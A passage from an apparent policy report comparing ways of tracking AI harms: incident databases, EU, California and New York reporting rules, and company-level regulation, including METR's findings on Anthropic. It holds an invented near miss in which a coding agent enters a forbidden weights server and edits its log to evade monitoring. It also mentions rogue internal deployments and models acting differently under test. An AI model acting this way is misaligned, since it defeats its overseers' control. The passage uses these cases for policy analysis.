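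Leicht accepts that his approach would allow some scams and job losses that tighter rules might prevent. It would also do nothing for a job applicant wrongly rejected by a small, cheap hiring tool. He replies that political capital is limited, and that piecemeal product rules invite a backlash that removes protections altogether. The EU's 16-month postponement of its Annex III rules partly supports his argument, although legislators kept the rules and added a ban at the same time.

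### Asking a chatbot for mental health advice

People ask general chatbots about anxiety, grief and suicidal thoughts, and Mengesha and colleagues have counted incidents in which some replies encouraged self-harm. Mental health advice is not on the Annex III list, so its main route to high-risk status is through medical device law, which depends on what the provider claims.

| Product | What its provider offers | Probable status under the AI Act |
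|---|---|---|
| The model developer's own chatbot | Help with any task | Must disclose that it is AI; high-risk only because of other, listed uses |
| Another firm's companion app | Someone to talk to | Must disclose that it is AI |
| Another firm's therapy app | Treatment for depression | Medical device; high-risk from August 2028 |

A person in distress could type the same message into all three and get much the same reply, but only the therapy app would need an outside check for this use. Under the law, the firm that openly claims to treat depression takes on the most duties, which gives companies a reason to be vague about what their products are for.

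The argument that deployers cannot fix the model does not apply to a developer's own chatbot, because the same company trains the model and runs the service. But the user chooses the chatbot's purpose, which makes rules for uses hard to apply. A student using a chatbot at home is not a "deployer" under the Act, and giving the student duties would be absurd.

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation if they fall within the eight existing areas, so it could try to add mental health support. Under its draft guidelines, a chatbot sold for every task would then be high-risk when used for mental health support, unless its provider consistently ruled out that use. The cheapest way to comply might be to make the chatbot refuse to discuss mental health, which could be the worst outcome for someone with nobody else to ask.

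The ninth ban suggests a better trigger. It covers an image generator whose provider never intended it to make fake nude pictures, if such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators could use the same test for chatbots, whatever companies say about their products. They could require the companies to prevent replies that encourage self-harm without banning conversations about mental health.

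Inspectors could test this, but they would need to know how many people use each product. Suppose three out of 1,000 scripted conversations about suicide produce a harmful reply. At that rate, a therapy app that has 10,000 such conversations a week would give 30 harmful replies a week. A general chatbot with 200 million weekly users, 0.25% of whom raise the subject once a week, would give 1,500. Only the companies know how many of these conversations take place on their products.

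Leicht's point about combined effects would still hold even if every reply were perfect. If a fifth of teenagers confided in software instead of friends, no single product would be responsible. Hoffmann excludes the effect of AI companions on relationships from her study because it rarely appears as a separate incident. Leicht's preferred rules on inputs would probably miss it too, since a companion app can run on a small model. Annual surveys of teenagers could detect the change, but they would not identify a company that could reverse it.

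## Tracking by event: risk registers and incident databases

Most public records of AI harm begin when a journalist reports something that has already gone wrong, whereas a hiring tool can enter the EU's database before it has scored any applicants. The best-known records of harm are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). The MIT AI Risk Repository, which often appears beside them, lists things that might go wrong, whether or not they have.

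### Four collections, four kinds of entry

Mengesha and colleagues give the sizes of the first two collections in 2026. Agarwal and Nene (2025) give AIAAIC's size for September 2024 in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*.

| Collection | What one entry stands for | Where entries come from | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A harmful or nearly harmful event, with every report about it | Volunteers' submissions, mostly news articles, which editors review | 1,460 incidents |
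| OECD monitor | A group of news articles that software takes to be about one event | An automated news feed | 9,218 incidents, 5,312 hazards |
| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy involving AI, algorithms or automation | Public submissions and media reports, which people review | 1,009 incidents, 411 issues |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | A risk, as one published framework describes it | 74 frameworks | 1,725 risks |

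The AI Incident Database has the most detailed rules, and its editors rewrote them in October. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If an ordinary password mistake exposes staff data that a company collected to train a model, the leak does not count as an incident. Editors add later news about the same event to the existing entry, so a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance is one incident even if a regulator opens an investigation months later.

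The new rules let editors file one entry for a campaign and another for a single episode within it, if the episode has its own date, victim or consequences. The voice fraud with 40 victims could have one entry for the campaign and another for a victim who sued the bank, so anyone adding up entries would count that victim twice. Dangers that have not yet led to an event go into a separate class, "issues". McGregor and colleagues proposed this class after two years of such submissions had piled up in the review queue.

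The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of volunteers. It defines an incident as any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It lists hazards separately. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-analysis service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then label each article separately, and if most articles about an event get a different label, the event's label changes to match.

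Hazards in the monitor can be quite abstract. In May 2024, newspapers reported that the US government was considering export controls on advanced models, and the monitor recorded this as a hazard. The software's explanation, in the entry titled *US Considers Export Controls on Advanced AI Models*, mentions the "plausible future risk of restricting AI model exports", so the monitor treated a plan to reduce a danger as a hazard. The entry also includes articles about a Chengdu court's online services and about how many employees use AI at work, although the software labelled both as background information. An unknown share of the 5,312 hazards must be of this kind.

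AIAAIC, an independent public-interest project, records controversies as well as incidents. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event that becomes public", in the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, that causes or could cause harm. A failure that a company keeps secret therefore does not count as an incident under this definition.

Agarwal and Nene think AIAAIC includes too much. They object to an entry on smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre and another on waste from a Microsoft one, since no AI application caused either. They also doubt that a copyright lawsuit over training data fits the OECD's definition. Under the AI Incident Database's test they are probably right about the smog, because the turbines would pollute the air whatever the computers were doing. But the OECD's definition is broader than they allow,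 since it includes harm that the *development* of an AI system causes indirectly and names both the environment and intellectual property. Smog from training a model would seem to qualify, and so would copying books to train one, if the copying broke the law.

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) describes MIT's database of risks, which researchers extracted from existing frameworks and taxonomies. A risk can have an entry even if it has never occurred. If 20 frameworks each mention biased hiring, the repository can have 20 entries for it, so the number of entries shows how much people have written about a risk and how finely they divided it up. The repository is more useful as a checklist, which a hospital could go through before buying a diagnostic tool.

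### Labels for causes and labels for harms

The MIT repository sorts its risks in two ways. Its causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether they do so intentionally, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy sorts risks by their effects into seven areas, such as misinformation and discrimination, which are divided into 24 narrower ones.

Suppose a lawyer files a brief citing court cases that a chatbot invented. A taxonomy of harm would record the damage to the client and the court's wasted time, while a taxonomy of cause would record that the chatbot made up the cases and the lawyer did not check them. The client's insurer needs the harm label, but the law firm needs the cause label because it could prevent a repeat by checking every citation, even if chatbots go on inventing them.

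In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues applied both kinds of label to 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and recorded who was harmed. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents, and facts made up by the system contributed to 56. Most of the incidents harmed people who were not using the system, such as the subject of a fake nude image. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most victims were users of the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. This is plausible, but the labelling method may also have contributed, because the earlier study used language models to assign its labels and Li and colleagues assigned theirs by hand.

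Press reports usually describe harms better than causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public databases rarely have an agent's activity logs or the reasoning it wrote down before acting. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, a news article may describe the leak accurately, but people outside the company may not know whether a hidden instruction fooled the agent, the user gave an ambiguous order or the email software had a bug. Editors using Goals, Methods, and Failures, a taxonomy of causes in the AI Incident Database, therefore mark each label as "known" or "potential". Hoffmann's six mechanisms, from the CSET report on uses, are also labels for causes, and she could not always choose between them.

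Harm labels can also rest on guesswork. When Li and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the advice had been wrong. This is a reasonable way to identify possible kinds of harm, but it overstates how much harm occurred. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* instead separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur.

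The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, but editors have not applied any of them to every entry. Some entries do not meet CSET's definition of harm, which requires a direct link between the harm and the AI system's behaviour, so the database publishes charts both for all incidents and for those that meet the definition. Sidhu and colleagues see little wrong with having many taxonomies, because different taxonomies answer different questions. They worry more about inconsistent definitions, especially in law, where the wording determines who has to report what.

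### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deadline for reporting one under Article 73 is two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for anything else. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, so the postponement of most high-risk rules to December 2027 has probably postponed most of these reports as well. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office under a separate article.

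California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" and lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

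The developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts the same definition but sets a 72-hour deadline. An earlier version of the act would have covered only events on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

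In an invented near miss, a company uses its own frontier model as a coding agent and tells it to stay off a server that stores model weights. The agent opens the server anyway and edits the activity log so that the company's monitoring software finds nothing unusual. An engineer happens to compare the log with a backup copy and shuts the agent down. Nobody is hurt and nothing is missing.

| Scheme | Would it cover the near miss? |
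|---|---|
| EU "serious incident" | No, because none of the four results followed |
| California and New York "critical safety incident" | Yes, if the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk |
| AI Incident Database | Probably, as a near harm, if someone submits a public report |
| OECD monitor | As a hazard, if the press covers it |
| AIAAIC | Yes, if it becomes public |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | No, although it may list the type of risk |

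The company would be the first to decide whether the risk had "materially increased", and it would have reasons to say no. Whether the AI Incident Database's editors would call the event a near harm depends on how the agent was stopped. An engineer's lucky discovery counts as outside intervention, but the editors would usually not call it a near harm if the monitoring software had blocked the agent as intended.

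SB 53's first three kinds of incident all require actual harm. The theft of a frontier model's weights would not meet the first definition if nobody had been hurt, although a warning at that point could be more useful than one after an attack. The Hugging Face intrusion would also have been hard to fit under these definitions, whatever the size of the models. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its own developer, so it would apply to a break-in at another company only if the model also hid the break-in from its developer.

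The EU's definition is easier to apply, since officials can usually establish that somebody died. But it provides no warning before the first victim. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely used system for this. A short, confidential form for near misses would be a small burden on companies, and full investigations could be reserved for actual harm.

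These reports may not reach the public databases. Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU reports go to different authorities, with no duty to combine or publish them, and that the American laws do not require public disclosure. Researchers will therefore have to keep working from press reports for some time.

### Why the totals mislead

The number of incidents in a database depends on exposure, the rate of harm per exposure and the share of harms that are reported. Because these three multiply, the count can rise much faster than the harm. Suppose people have a million risky conversations with chatbots in one year, one in 1,000 ends badly, and one in 100 of those makes the news. That gives 1,000 bad outcomes and ten database entries. The next year there are three million risky conversations, but better safeguards cut the rate of bad outcomes to one in 2,000. A widely reported lawsuit has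 made journalists more alert, and they now cover one bad outcome in 25. Bad outcomes rise by half, to 1,500, while new entries rise sixfold, to 60.

The number of bad outcomes rose by half, from 1,000 to 1,500, while the danger per conversation halved. But a reader who saw the entries rise from ten to 60 might conclude that chatbots had become six times as dangerous.

To separate these factors, Mengesha and colleagues fill in the four parts of their question for chatbots and self-harm as follows.

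| Part | Self-harm question |
|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between US users and conversational AI systems |
| Opportunity | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The system encourages the user, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | One calendar year |

The risk event here is a bad reply, whether or not the user acted on it. A question about suicides would need different data and could have a different answer. Analysts can also make a question too narrow. If the subject were teenagers and the risk event a death by suicide, a search would find few matching cases and many near matches, such as suicides by adults or nonfatal attempts.

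The analyst then estimates two totals for each period, harm and exposure. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources, then asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. Incident databases supply only a minimum for harm, since the true total cannot be lower than what they have recorded.

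Comparing the two periods puts each question in one of four classes, or leaves it unclassifiable.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

### The self-harm case

A language model matched two AI Incident Database entries for 2024 to this question, and each describes one person's suicide. Of the 12 entries it matched for 2025, six concern individuals, three describe safety tests that drew out harmful replies, and three are composites that describe a pattern across many users. Two of the composites account for nearly all of the 10,014 to 110,025 harms that the 2025 entries represent.

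The same kind of search in the OECD's monitor gave a different result, with eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed composites and duplicates, one case was left for 2024 and three for 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated the real number using figures from OpenAI. The company had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and it had published how often its models responded badly to difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers applied these figures to all chatbots in the United States. They estimated that chatbots replied badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Both the 0.15% and the 60% could be fairly inaccurate for other companies' products, and a failure rate from difficult test cases probably overstates the rate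 in ordinary conversations.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The classification is "mitigating" because harm per conversation fell while exposure rose. That label is easy to misread, since an estimated 1.6 million more conversations went wrong in 2025 than in 2024. Even the highest count from the AI Incident Database covers less than 3% of the estimated harm in 2025.

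The paper gives weights of 58.6% to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating, but these are not simple probabilities. The researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then ran simulations. Harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the simulations and rises in about 14%. The method subtracts the second figure from the first, divides the resulting 68% between the possible classes and treats everything else as unclassifiable. If the assumptions are right, the chance that chatbots became safer per conversation is closer to 80% than to 60%.

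Yearly totals also hide what happened within 2025. The paper's assumptions allow a rough estimate for single months. (The number of users in July is an interpolation.)

| Month | Weekly US users | Relevant conversations that month | Harmful share | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34 million | 220,000 | 60% | 130,000 |
| July 2025 | 160 million | 1 million | 60% | 600,000 |
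| December 2025 | 243 million | 1.6 million | 8% | 130,000 |

On this estimate, harm rose until the summer of 2025 and then fell by almost four-fifths, back to its level two years earlier, even though chatbots had seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period. An official who saw only "harm up by 1.7" might therefore call for urgent new rules just after the problem had shrunk. However, the estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots improved as much as OpenAI's. OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to about 60% over the two years, and companion apps, which are popular with teenagers, may have improved less or not at all.

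### When better data exists, and when none does

US regulators require companies to report certain self-driving car crashes, and the records list 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5, and the weight on "mitigating" is 91%. Because reporting is mandatory, the crash counts are far more reliable than any of the data in the self-harm case, although the mileage still comes from industry announcements.

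Three of the paper's five questions ended as unclassifiable: AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and investment scams that use deepfakes. Two of these are crimes, and criminals do not report failed attempts, so nobody knows how many attempts there are. Even the harm is uncertain. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but older surveys suggest that only about one in 20 victims of consumer fraud complains to an official body or a consumer group. Police departments do not publish how often they run facial recognition searches, so the rate of wrongful arrests per search is unknown too. "Unclassifiable" is a useful result if it prompts somebody to collect the missing figure. For facial recognition, a law requiring police to publish their number of searches would provide much of the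 missing data.

### What press-based records miss

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to enter a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives and pass it to someone who reports it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. Losses compound from one filter to the next. If a crash involving a self-driving car has a 95% chance of passing each filter, 74% of such crashes reach the database. If a subtler harm has a 50% chance at each filter, fewer than 2% of cases do. If the two were equally common, the database would contain 47 crashes for every case of the subtler harm.

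Their example of a harm that rarely gets recorded is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only a rejection. None can afford a lawsuit, no reporter investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

The definitions of an incident also exclude slow harms. Li and colleagues note that both of their databases treat an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition requires it to be sudden. A gradual loss of critical thinking among students, for example, has no specific date. The researchers also expect sensational, easily understood stories such as deepfakes to be over-reported, and employees' unauthorised use of AI at work to be under-reported because the people involved hide it.

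What a small group of contributors reads also has a large influence on what the AI Incident Database contains. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received by 2026, 123 named people had sent 84%. Most of them submit articles they come across, though they also use alerts and translation software to find some foreign stories. Atherton and McGregor say that wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language stories are probably over-represented, and advise editors to search local outlets and use non-English search terms.

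Mengesha and colleagues deal with reporting bias mainly by comparing periods. If reporters miss 99% of a harm in both years, the error cancels out of the ratio. This works only while the bias stays constant, and the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* found that coverage of some themes rises while coverage of others falls or fluctuates. Coverage of chatbots and suicide has probably changed too, given the lawsuits of 2025 and 2026. For their own self-harm estimate, the researchers avoided this problem by using OpenAI's figures instead of press reports, but the estimate then depends on one company's willingness to publish and on how it chose to measure.

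The researchers recommend surveys and company data for harms that are too common, private or diffuse for people to report one by one. Surveying rejected applicants about where they lived could reveal the credit-scoring case, but someone would first have to suspect the lender. The researchers admit that this method cannot discover a new kind of harm, because the analyst has to name the harm before asking about it. Incident databases are better at revealing new harms. A single odd entry, such as the first lawyer to file invented cases, can alert thousands of people to a problem they had not thought of, though it does not show how common the problem is.

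Counts by company are especially easy to misuse. The AI Incident Database has a page for each organisation that shows how many incidents name it as developer or deployer. Atherton and McGregor warn that a high number may reflect a wide range of products or the habits of past editors, and that merging two records for the same company can suddenly raise its total. A company with 60 entries and a billion users has a hundredth as many entries per user as a company with six entries and a million users.

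## Tracking by developer: rules for organisations

Incident totals are a poor way to compare companies, but a company is the easiest thing for a regulator to deal with. Unlike a technique or a downloaded file, it has a registered name, an address and directors who must respond to the regulator. Much of American banking and insurance law already applies to firms more than to their products. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) makes the fullest case for treating AI developers the same way. Ball wrote his part before he joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

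### The argument for regulating companies

The paper concerns only the most advanced AI. Its argument has six premises.

1. Nobody yet understands the worst risks of such AI well, so a law should first help officials and the public learn about them.
2. Training compute is an increasingly poor guide to which models are dangerous.
3. Dangerous abilities are also a poor trigger, because they are hard to measure during training and developers would have a reason not to look.
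4. Some risks do not come from the features of any model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee whom nobody vetted might sabotage the company's safety systems.
5. Rules for uses place duties on the wrong people, since a customer cannot detect or repair a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training.
6. Few companies work at the frontier, perhaps five to ten in the United States. They change more slowly than their products, and they control how models are trained, secured and used.

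Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should apply to companies based on their characteristics, and should cover each company's risky activities as a whole.

The fourth premise is the strongest, because it would hold even if officials could measure models perfectly. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One is a capable agent that has no secret data about biological weapons, and the other is much weaker but has some. Testing either model alone might reveal little danger. The danger arises if somebody connects them, and whether that happens depends on the company's access rules.

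Their comparison with banks also helps, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory. A chatbot on its developer's servers is like the bank's product, since the developer can change its filters or instructions at any time.

The fifth premise is convincing for deception but not for ordinary discrimination, which an employer can find in its own hiring records. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a bad use-based rule is Texas bill HB 1709, which might have required a firm to do an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. This example is more an argument against a badly drafted list of uses than against having a list at all.

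Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered companies might have to report regularly on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in the models they train, store or deploy. Between reports, they would disclose decisions likely to substantially increase abilities or risk. Nobody would have to decide whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model or two. Officials would still have to define "major", and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that measuring abilities remains difficult.

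A spending test also needs accounting rules. Suppose a company spends $2.2 billion on chips that both train models and serve customers. If it assigns 40% of that to research, the total is $880 million, which is below the $1 billion threshold, and the company is exempt. If it assigns 50%, the total is $1.1 billion and the company is covered. Disputes over these allocations should be rarer than disputes over compute, because the leading developers spend far more than $1 billion.

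Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep rules on models and uses but give them a smaller role. They leave aside narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, and note that existing law already bans many harmful uses, including identity fraud. Some of a company's duties could still apply to particular models. They also suggest a compromise in which a company becomes subject to the company-level rules once it trains a model above a compute threshold, and its duties then cover all its risky activities.

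In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, is concerned more with what outsiders should examine than with the trigger. His unit is the organisation. For example, a large number of requests about flaws in an open-source library could come from the people who maintain it or from a government agency planning attacks. Telling them apart takes staff who investigate accounts, and testing a single system would not show whether a company employs such staff.

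Brundage also describes a "Volkswagen problem", after the cars whose software behaved differently during emissions tests. An inspector who suspects that a developer has supplied a specially prepared model cannot settle this by testing the model further, because the evidence would be in the company's records and in what its engineers say. Brundage would keep testing systems as part of a wider assessment of whether companies follow their own safety policies, which he notes change much less often than products do.

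### The revenue test in SB 53

California's SB 53 is close to the compromise that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. A company becomes a "frontier developer" by training, or starting to train, a model above the law's compute threshold. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year (Mayer Brown, 2025). An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to the California Assembly analysis. New York has since replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with the same revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

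California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes as company-wide. Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. The table compares how SB 53 and the $1 billion spending test apply to four invented firms.

| Firm | Revenue | Spending on AI research | Largest training run | SB 53 | $1 billion test |
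|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | $6 billion | $4 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ | All duties | Covered |
| Laboratory with no product yet | None | $1.5 billion | 2 × 10²⁶ | Incident reports, plus a transparency report if it releases a model | Covered |
| Chatbot company with efficient methods | $6 billion | $4 billion | 9 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Covered |
| Start-up with a virus-design model | $5 million | $20 million | 10²⁴ | Not covered | Not covered |

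The third firm is the most worrying for California. If Kaplan is right that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run, a very large company could fall outside SB 53 altogether. The second firm shows that a laboratory with little revenue can still build something dangerous with investors' money.

A revenue test also lags behind a developer's growth. A frontier developer that earned $200 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. The $1 billion test avoids most of this delay because it includes planned spending.

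Companies largely decide what their frameworks contain. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. SB 53 allows such changes. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, a company must publish any material change within 30 days, with a short reason. The public can therefore see when a company drops a promise, but the company can still weaken the standard it must meet.

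### Models that never leave the laboratory

Suppose a developer uses thousands of copies of its strongest model internally to write code and run experiments, and sells only a smaller model distilled from it. A register of products would list only the smaller model. A register of models could include the stronger one, but the entry would not show which servers the copies can change, who reads their logs or whether anyone could stop them all at once.

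METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which METR's researchers had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They concluded that agents in use inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people knowing. The study required information about both the models and how the companies used them.

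SB 53 partly covers this. According to PolicyRisk, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another written schedule. The laboratory in the table would not have to send any summaries because it has no revenue, although it might use its models in the same way.

### The speed of research

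The pace at which a company improves its models is a property of the company rather than of any single model. Suppose a company finishes models that score 150 in January, 157 in July and 171 the following January, but releases only the first and last. Outsiders see a gain of 21 points in a year. Only the company can see that its pace doubled, from seven points in the first half of the year to 14 in the second.

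The best evidence of such a change comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

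METR's estimate of "twice" is a best guess. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main calculation gives 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR's possible explanations for that lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, though METR took no payment for the work.

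Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects two years of normal progress in a single year, automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

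One day earlier, the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that Anthropic was uncertain but did not think the model had met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because this one was about a single model and the other was about the company. A register of models would have listed the threshold as not met, while a register of companies would have listed it as met.

Including expected progress makes the threshold a better warning, since benchmarks show faster research only after it has happened. It also makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic kept METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models. Even the observed acceleration was close to the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put it below a factor of two, and METR calculated from the private version that it was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's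 Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

Anthropic also largely decides what happens when the threshold is reached, and no regulator set the threshold or has to act on it. At that point, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and publish risk reports for outside review. It also makes more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

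A law could require every large developer to report the same measurements. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes three that Anthropic published in September: how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Compute is probably the best place to start because officials can verify it more easily. A company-wide total would also include the synthetic data, experiments and abandoned runs that are hard to assign to one model. Developers could give the regulator their forecasts in confidence, which would address Anthropic's worry about helping its rivals.

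### Small firms, spin-offs and published weights

Neither company test in the table covers the start-up with the virus-design model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous models from firms behind the frontier. They suggest that a separate company-based scheme might cover such models if only a few firms could build them. The investment firm a16z, which backs start-ups, argues in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* that tests based on compute or training cost will not reliably exempt small developers. It may be right, but a revenue test would exempt a start-up designing viruses as well as one writing adverts. A low compute threshold for models trained on biological data, like the one in President Biden's order, would distinguish the two, which is a good reason to keep some model-based rules.

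A company that spends $1.8 billion on research could try to stay below a spending threshold by splitting that spending between two subsidiaries at $900 million each. Rules can limit this by counting affiliates together. *California SB 53* (2025), for example, counts revenue across affiliates and defines an affiliate by direct or indirect control. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that courts and bank regulators have long experience with such tricks, and that the tricks would be obvious among so few companies.

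A genuine departure is harder to deal with. Suppose 20 researchers leave with a valuable training method and found a firm in which their old employer holds a 30% stake but has no control. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, New York requires large, privately held developers to file details of their ownership, but the new firm would start with no revenue and be too small to file. Requiring every frontier developer to name its main investors would cost little and would help officials notice the connection.

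Company rules mostly don't apply to firms that build on open weights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that, under New York's law, a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on other developers' models is not a frontier developer. That exemption makes sense for a bank with a chatbot, but less sense for a firm that spends $50,000 fine-tuning a published model until it never refuses a request. California's definition counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning, so a lawyer could argue that anyone who fine-tunes a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations becomes a frontier developer. Taken literally, the definition would include hobbyists, and the legislature should clarify it.

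The comparison with banks also no longer holds once a developer publishes a model's weights, because a downloaded model is more like a pill that has left the factory. If a developer spends $1.2 billion on research in 2027, publishes its best model and then cuts its budget to $300 million a year, the $1 billion test stops applying to it in 2029. Copies of the model remain in use, so a decision to publish weights would be an obvious one to disclose in advance under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme. Legislators could require the developer to keep reporting newly discovered dangers in a published model for several years, even after it falls below the threshold. That would help people who run the model protect themselves, but a bankrupt developer would not be around to report anything.

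## Hazards that fall between the units, and records that link them

In the invented voice fraud, a small firm fine-tuned a published speech model and built it into a customer-service product. A gang then used the product to imitate 40 people and ask their relatives for money. The table shows how each kind of scheme applies to the fraud, assuming that the model took fewer than 10²³ operations to train and that neither its developer nor the firm earns much.

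| Scheme | Does it record the fraud, and as what? | Who must act? |
|---|---|---|
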